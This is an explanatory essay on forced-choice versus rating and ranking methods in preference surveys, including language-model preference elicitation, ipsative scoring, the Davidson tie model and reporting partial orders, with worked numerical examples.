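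Comparisons can cost more than ratings. Five answers to a question need only five ratings, but they form ten pairs to compare. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for about 24,600 ratings by GPT-3.5 Turbo and $600 for about 46,500 comparisons, each run in both orders. Comparisons can also be unreliable. When they checked one person's comparisons against the majority verdict of three others, the agreement was only 62.7%, counting half a point when just one side had answered "equal".

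Forced picks work best when one answer is clearly better, for instance because the other contains a serious mistake. Few annotators are then indifferent or torn, length and style matter less, and ratings and comparisons are more likely to agree. Early language models produced many such pairs. As models improve, both answers to a question will more often be good, and annotators will more often have to pick between answers they would call equal if they could.

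## When is forcing a choice justified, and how can the ranking be checked?

When people can answer "equal," some will give that answer, or the same high rating, to nearly everything. A forced choice can then bring out differences that they do see. Forcing a choice is easiest to justify when people find every option important, or when they will face the same choice in real life.

### When everything is important

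The psychologist Milton Rokeach designed a widely studied questionnaire in which people rank two lists of eighteen values each. Rating the values one at a time would be quicker, but people tend to rate all of them as important. Alwin and Krosnick's *The measurement of values in surveys* compared ranking and rating using data from the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults.

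*The Measurement of Values for Children* describes the experiment, in which a survey randomly assigned people to rank or rate thirteen qualities that a child might have. In the ranking group, 655 parents picked the three most desirable qualities and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important of all. In the rating group, 318 parents rated each quality on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important". The table shows five of the qualities, with both methods scored from 0 to 4.

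| Quality | Average score when ranked | Put it in the top three | Average score when rated | Rated it "extremely important" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 3.12 | 66% | 3.64 | 66% |
| Good sense | 2.46 | 41% | 3.31 | 40% |
| Obedience | 2.38 | 32% | 3.30 | 45% |
| Interest in how and why things happen | 1.64 | 17% | 3.00 | 27% |
| Acting as a boy or girl should | 0.84 | 3% | 2.71 | 25% |

The two methods put the thirteen qualities in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.966). A researcher who wants only the average order could therefore use ratings, which by one estimate take a third of the time. But the ratings are much closer together, and even the lowest average is not far from "very important".

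The rankings also better showed how much parents differ in stressing self-direction, such as curiosity and good judgment, or conformity, such as obedience and manners. Education, occupation, income, race and religion explained 44% of this variation among parents who ranked the qualities, but only 27% among those who rated them. If the ranking group had mostly been breaking ties at random, their backgrounds would not have predicted their answers so well. However, Rankin and Grube found in 1980 that ratings of Rokeach's values predicted slightly better than rankings, so the advantage may not extend to other lists.

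Similar results exist for language models. In *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, personality tests in both formats. The forced-choice results separated the models more clearly and depended less on temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. But clearer separation is useful only if the models really differ, and forcing every model to put some traits above others could produce differences even if they don't.

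### When the real decision is forced

Clayton and colleagues argue that forced choices between profiles are realistic because people can't avoid trade-offs in real life. For example, a voter may like everything about a candidate except one policy. This is a good argument when people must choose one of the options in the real decision too. A surgeon with one donor kidney and two suitable patients can't treat both. The hospital could draw lots, however, and a survey should offer that answer if the hospital would consider it. The argument is weaker for voters and shoppers, who can abstain or buy nothing.

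Researchers can also test whether forced choices predict real decisions. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on individual immigrants' citizenship applications. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant and voted yes or no in secret. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compares these votes with a 2014 survey of 1,979 Swiss citizens from the same municipalities. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of five formats for judging invented applicants, who had much the same attributes as those on the leaflets.

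They then compared 21 effects, such as how much more often people rejected applicants from Turkey than those from the Netherlands. The gaps in the table are in percentage points. The last column shows how well each format predicted the share of voters who rejected each real applicant. A model based on the votes themselves reached 0.58.

| Format | Average gap from the real effects | Largest gap | Correlation with the real votes |
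|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 | 0.44 |
| Two applicants in a table, choose one | 4 | 21 | 0.34 |
| Two applicants described in text, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 | 0.29 |
| One applicant in a table, accept or reject | 5 | 19 | 0.29 |
| One applicant described in text, accept or reject | 4 | 17 | 0.26 |

In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar Dutch applicants. The forced format reproduced this main result well. Its largest error was overstating the advantage of being born in Switzerland by 21 points.

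But the same table of two applicants worked better when respondents could accept both or reject both. The study is therefore better evidence for showing options side by side than for forcing a choice between them. Hainmueller and colleagues think seeing two applicants made people pay more attention. Among respondents who saw two in a table, 56% accepted every applicant, compared with 70% of those who saw one in a table and 72% of those who read about one in a text.

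The comparison is somewhat unfair to the forced format, because the referendums were not contests between applicants. Forced choices might predict better if a town had one place and two applicants. No format predicted the share of applicants that voters would reject. Voters rejected 37%, while the best format implied 21%, and a forced choice between two applicants always gives a rejection rate of 50%.

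The researchers also gave the forced format to students and staff at a university in Zurich. The average gap was 7 points and the largest was 28. These respondents did not penalise applicants from Turkey or Yugoslavia, so the choice of respondents evidently mattered more than the format.

Even a ranking that matches real votes can fail the endorsement test. The Swiss constitution prohibits discrimination by origin, and some people who voted against Turkish applicants might well agree with that prohibition.

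### Scores that always add up to the same total

In the American survey, every parent in the ranking group gave out 26 points: 4 for the best quality, 3 for each of the next two, 2 for each of the seven in the middle, 1 for each of the next two and 0 for the last. A parent who cared deeply about all thirteen qualities could therefore get the same scores as one who cared little about any of them. Such scores, which psychologists call ipsative, show which qualities a person values more than others, but not whether one person values a quality more than another person does.

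Ipsative scores also create correlations between values that may not exist, because a point given to one value leaves one fewer for the others. According to *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012), if the scores for *k* traits vary equally, their average correlation must be −1/(k − 1), whatever the respondents are like. That is −0.5 for three traits and about −0.03 for thirty.

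The parents' answers are hard to interpret. Self-direction and conformity were opposites in the rankings but had a positive correlation of 0.68 in the ratings. *The Measurement of Values for Children* attributes this to parents who rate everything highly. Many parents may also want children who are both curious and obedient, which a ranking cannot show.

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011), in *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, developed a method for recovering people's absolute levels from forced choices. In their questionnaires, people choose between statements such as "I manage to relax easily" and "I am careful over detail". As in Thurstone's model, the person picks whichever statement appeals more at that moment, but here the appeal also depends on the person's own traits:

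P(picks statement 1 over statement 2) = Φ((m + λ1 × a − λ2 × b) / n)

Here *a* and *b* are the person's levels of the two traits, each λ is how strongly a statement reflects its trait, *m* is the difference in the statements' general popularity, and *n* is the amount of noise. If the λs are equal and positive, *a* and *b* affect the answer only through their difference, so someone with levels of 3 and 2 will answer just like someone with levels of 1 and 0.

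Making some statements negative, such as "I struggle to organize my paperwork", solves this. The λ for that statement is negative, so the minus sign in the formula becomes a plus and the answer depends on the sum of *a* and *b*. The questionnaire can then measure both the difference and the sum. If the difference is 1 and the sum is 5, the levels are 3 and 2.

In simulations with two unrelated traits and twelve pairs of statements, the estimated trait levels correlated with the true levels at about 0.87 when some statements were negative and at about 0.6 when all were positive. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares also tested a questionnaire on 438 volunteers in Britain. For five personality traits, the levels estimated from the volunteers' forced choices correlated at 0.69 to 0.82 with those estimated from their ratings.

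However, negative statements undermine one of the main reasons for using forced choice. Employers use it because a job applicant who must choose between two equally flattering statements has no obvious way to cheat. If one statement is unflattering, the applicant can pick the other. In *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020) simulated questionnaires without negative statements. The scores remained partly ipsative even with thirty traits, and in most realistic conditions they were not reliable enough.

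Questionnaires about values would probably have the same difficulty, since few people would say they are indifferent to honesty. A simpler remedy is to collect both rankings and ratings, using the rankings to order a person's values and the ratings to measure how much the person cares about each one. The ratings will still cluster, but they may distinguish a person who cares about everything from one who cares about little.

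### Five checks on a forced ranking

Researchers can offer "equal" and "I can't compare them" as separate answers, and word them as explicitly as the others. For example, if the other answers say who dies, the neutral ones should too. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants used their two neutral answers for different kinds of pairs. Language models also differ in which neutral answer they prefer. When Mahajan and colleagues offered "equal preference" and "depends", Gemma 3 4B chose "equal preference" in about 70% of cases, while Qwen 3 8B mostly chose "depends" when asked about abstract values. A respondent who answers "depends" may also mean that they could rank the options if they knew more about the situation.

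A few questions with an obvious answer, like the single-headset menus in St Andrews, can show how many people choose a neutral answer just to save effort. Researchers can also ask everyone who answers "equal" which option they would pick if they had to. This records both the indifference and any slight leaning, though respondents may resent the second question.

The studies of age-blind cars differed in both their participants and the wording of the neutral answer, so they cannot show how much the wording mattered. Randomly assigning participants to the wordings would have shown this.

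Randomly assigning people to question formats requires a large sample. If opinion is split about evenly, a survey needs roughly 390 people per format for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference, and about 1,570 per format for a five-point difference. Random assignment also compares only groups, so it cannot identify which of the people who had to choose would have answered "equal".

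**Repeated questions.** In conjoint experiments, people choose the same profile only about 75% of the time when they see a pair again. Asking one question twice adds little to a survey, and Clayton and colleagues note that researchers who didn't repeat a question can estimate the error rate in a separate survey afterwards. Repetition detects careless or wavering answers, but not a habit of breaking every tie by the same rule.

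If researchers ask about every pair of options equally often, a circle of choices is less likely to produce a false ranking, and HodgeRank can measure how much of the data a ranking leaves out. Asking about every pair becomes difficult with long lists. Ten options form 45 pairs, but the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* would form 124,750, so researchers would have to divide the pairs among many respondents or leave some out.

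Deleting undecided answers can also give pairs unequal weight in the fitted ranking. If half the respondents decline to compare A with B, that pair counts half as much as a pair that everyone answered. The *AI Values Dashboard* has this problem because it drops refusals.

Researchers can check a ranking by showing it to the respondents and asking whether they agree with it. The Moral Machine came close to this with sliders that started at an estimate of the user's preferences and let the user change it. But people may accept whatever a researcher shows them. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, some participants changed their choices to obey an absurd rule.

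A better version would show some respondents their own ranking and others a stranger's, without telling them which. If 70% accept their own and 65% accept a stranger's, their approval is very weak evidence that a ranking reflects their values. The lists should also be short. Mahajan and colleagues report that when Liu and colleagues instructed language models to follow a set of values, agreement improved by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six. Mahajan and colleagues' own instructions listed sixteen values and rarely helped. People might find a list that long just as hard to judge.

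### How to count the people who say "equal"

Suppose that 100 people compare A and B. Eight choose A, two choose B and ninety say that the two are equal. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists three common ways to fit such answers into the Bradley–Terry model, and they give very different results:

| What happens to the ties | Wins for A | Wins for B | A's share | Strength gap |
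|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers drop them | 8 | 2 | 80% | 1.39 |
| Each counts as half a win for both | 53 | 47 | 53% | 0.12 |
| Each counts as a full win for both | 98 | 92 | 52% | 0.06 |

Suppose that, in a group of 100 people, 8 prefer A, 2 prefer B and 90 are indifferent. Dropping the ties gives the same gap as if 80 people had chosen A and 20 had chosen B, with nobody indifferent. Counting each tie as half a win for each option is better, but it gives the same result as a group split 53 to 47 in which everybody has a firm view, because a single number can't distinguish indifference from disagreement.

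In 1970, the statistician R. R. Davidson extended the model with a second number, δ, which measures how common ties are. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, describe it. Write αA for exp(sA) and αB for exp(sB), where *s* is an option's strength as before. The three answers then occur in these proportions:

A wins : B wins : tie = αA : αB : δ × √(αA × αB)

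With only one pair, researchers can calculate δ by dividing the number of ties by the square root of the product of the two win counts. Here, δ is 90 / √(8 × 2), or 22.5. As a check, αA can be set to 4 and αB to 1, because A won four times as often as B. The proportions of A wins, B wins and ties are then 4 : 1 : 45, or 8%, 2% and 90%, which match the counts.

| Choose A | Choose B | Say "equal" | Strength gap | δ |
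|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 40 | 10 | 50 | 1.39 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 90 | 1.39 | 22.5 |

All three groups have the same strength gap, and only δ shows that the last group is almost entirely indifferent. With a δ of 22.5, the gap would have to be about 6.2, or odds of 500 to 1, for half the people to state a preference. The last group's gap of 1.39 is also very uncertain, because it depends on ten people who split 8 to 2. Ten coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 11% of the time.

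When every pair appears equally often, Davidson's model ranks the options in the same order as a league table that gives two points for a win and one for a tie. Firth and colleagues note that this holds for any value of δ. A researcher who publishes only the order therefore leaves out the main finding about a group like the last one.

The choice of model also affects what the ties mean. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes Davidson's model as "gated", meaning that it treats whether people state a preference as separate from which option they prefer. An older model by Rao and Kupper treats a tie as a difference too small to pass a threshold, as did the model that fitted the answers about saving women. For the 8, 2 and 90, Rao and Kupper's model gives a strength gap of 0.72, while Davidson's gives 1.39.

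If the neutral answer were removed and the strengths stayed the same, Davidson's model would therefore predict that 80% pick A, while Rao and Kupper's would predict 67%. Researchers could test these predictions by asking the ninety undecided people which option they would pick if they had to. The difference may also matter for AI training, since *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts both models to DPO.

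Davidson's model was designed to handle ties, but in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* it unexpectedly described the data worse than the simple shortcuts did. Its basic form uses one δ for all pairs, as does Chawla and colleagues' mixture. It also assumes that ties are most common between options of equal strength. Someone torn between law and music breaks this assumption, because a better-paid job in law leaves that person just as torn. Researchers should therefore count "I can't compare them" separately from ties.

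### Reporting a partial order

If people do not rank every pair, the result should not be a complete list. A partial order ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Suppose a town asks 100 residents to compare four projects, two at a time, and offers both neutral answers:

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | "Equal" | "Can't compare" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic or school | 14 | 12 | 16 | 58 | not comparable |
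| Clinic or library | 71 | 6 | 13 | 10 | clinic first |
| Clinic or pool | 78 | 4 | 9 | 9 | clinic first |
| School or library | 66 | 8 | 15 | 11 | school first |
| School or pool | 74 | 5 | 12 | 9 | school first |
| Library or pool | 12 | 9 | 70 | 9 | equal |

A conventional analysis that dropped the neutral answers would rank the clinic first, then the school, the library and the pool. But the residents' answers support only part of this ranking. Most residents put the clinic and the school above the library and the pool. Most also consider the library and the pool equal, and most cannot compare the clinic with the school.

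The town should treat the two unranked pairs differently. If the library and the pool are equally good, it can build whichever is cheaper. A small saving would not settle the choice between the clinic and the school, so the council needs another reason, such as one need being more urgent, or a procedure that residents accept.

Here, an answer becomes the result only if more than half of all respondents give it. If no answer does, the result is "unsettled". Researchers should fix such a rule before they see the data, and publish the full percentages so that readers can apply a different one. If the majorities form a circle, researchers should report it and place its options in one block. Okahara and colleagues' two summaries, which list ranked blocks and credible wins, suit such results well.

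Researchers should also distinguish pairs that people could not rank from pairs they never compared. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares explain how to do this when a person sees four statements and marks one as "most like me" and another as "least like me". The two marks determine the order in five of the six pairs. The sixth pair, the two unmarked statements, is left blank rather than recorded as a tie, because the person was not asked to compare them.

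Sometimes a complete order is unavoidable, as when a hospital has to put patients on a waiting list. The hospital can still keep the public's partial order as its record of what people value, and complete the list with its own rule, such as drawing lots between patients the public did not rank against each other. If it publishes that rule, patients can see which part of the order came from the public and which the hospital added.
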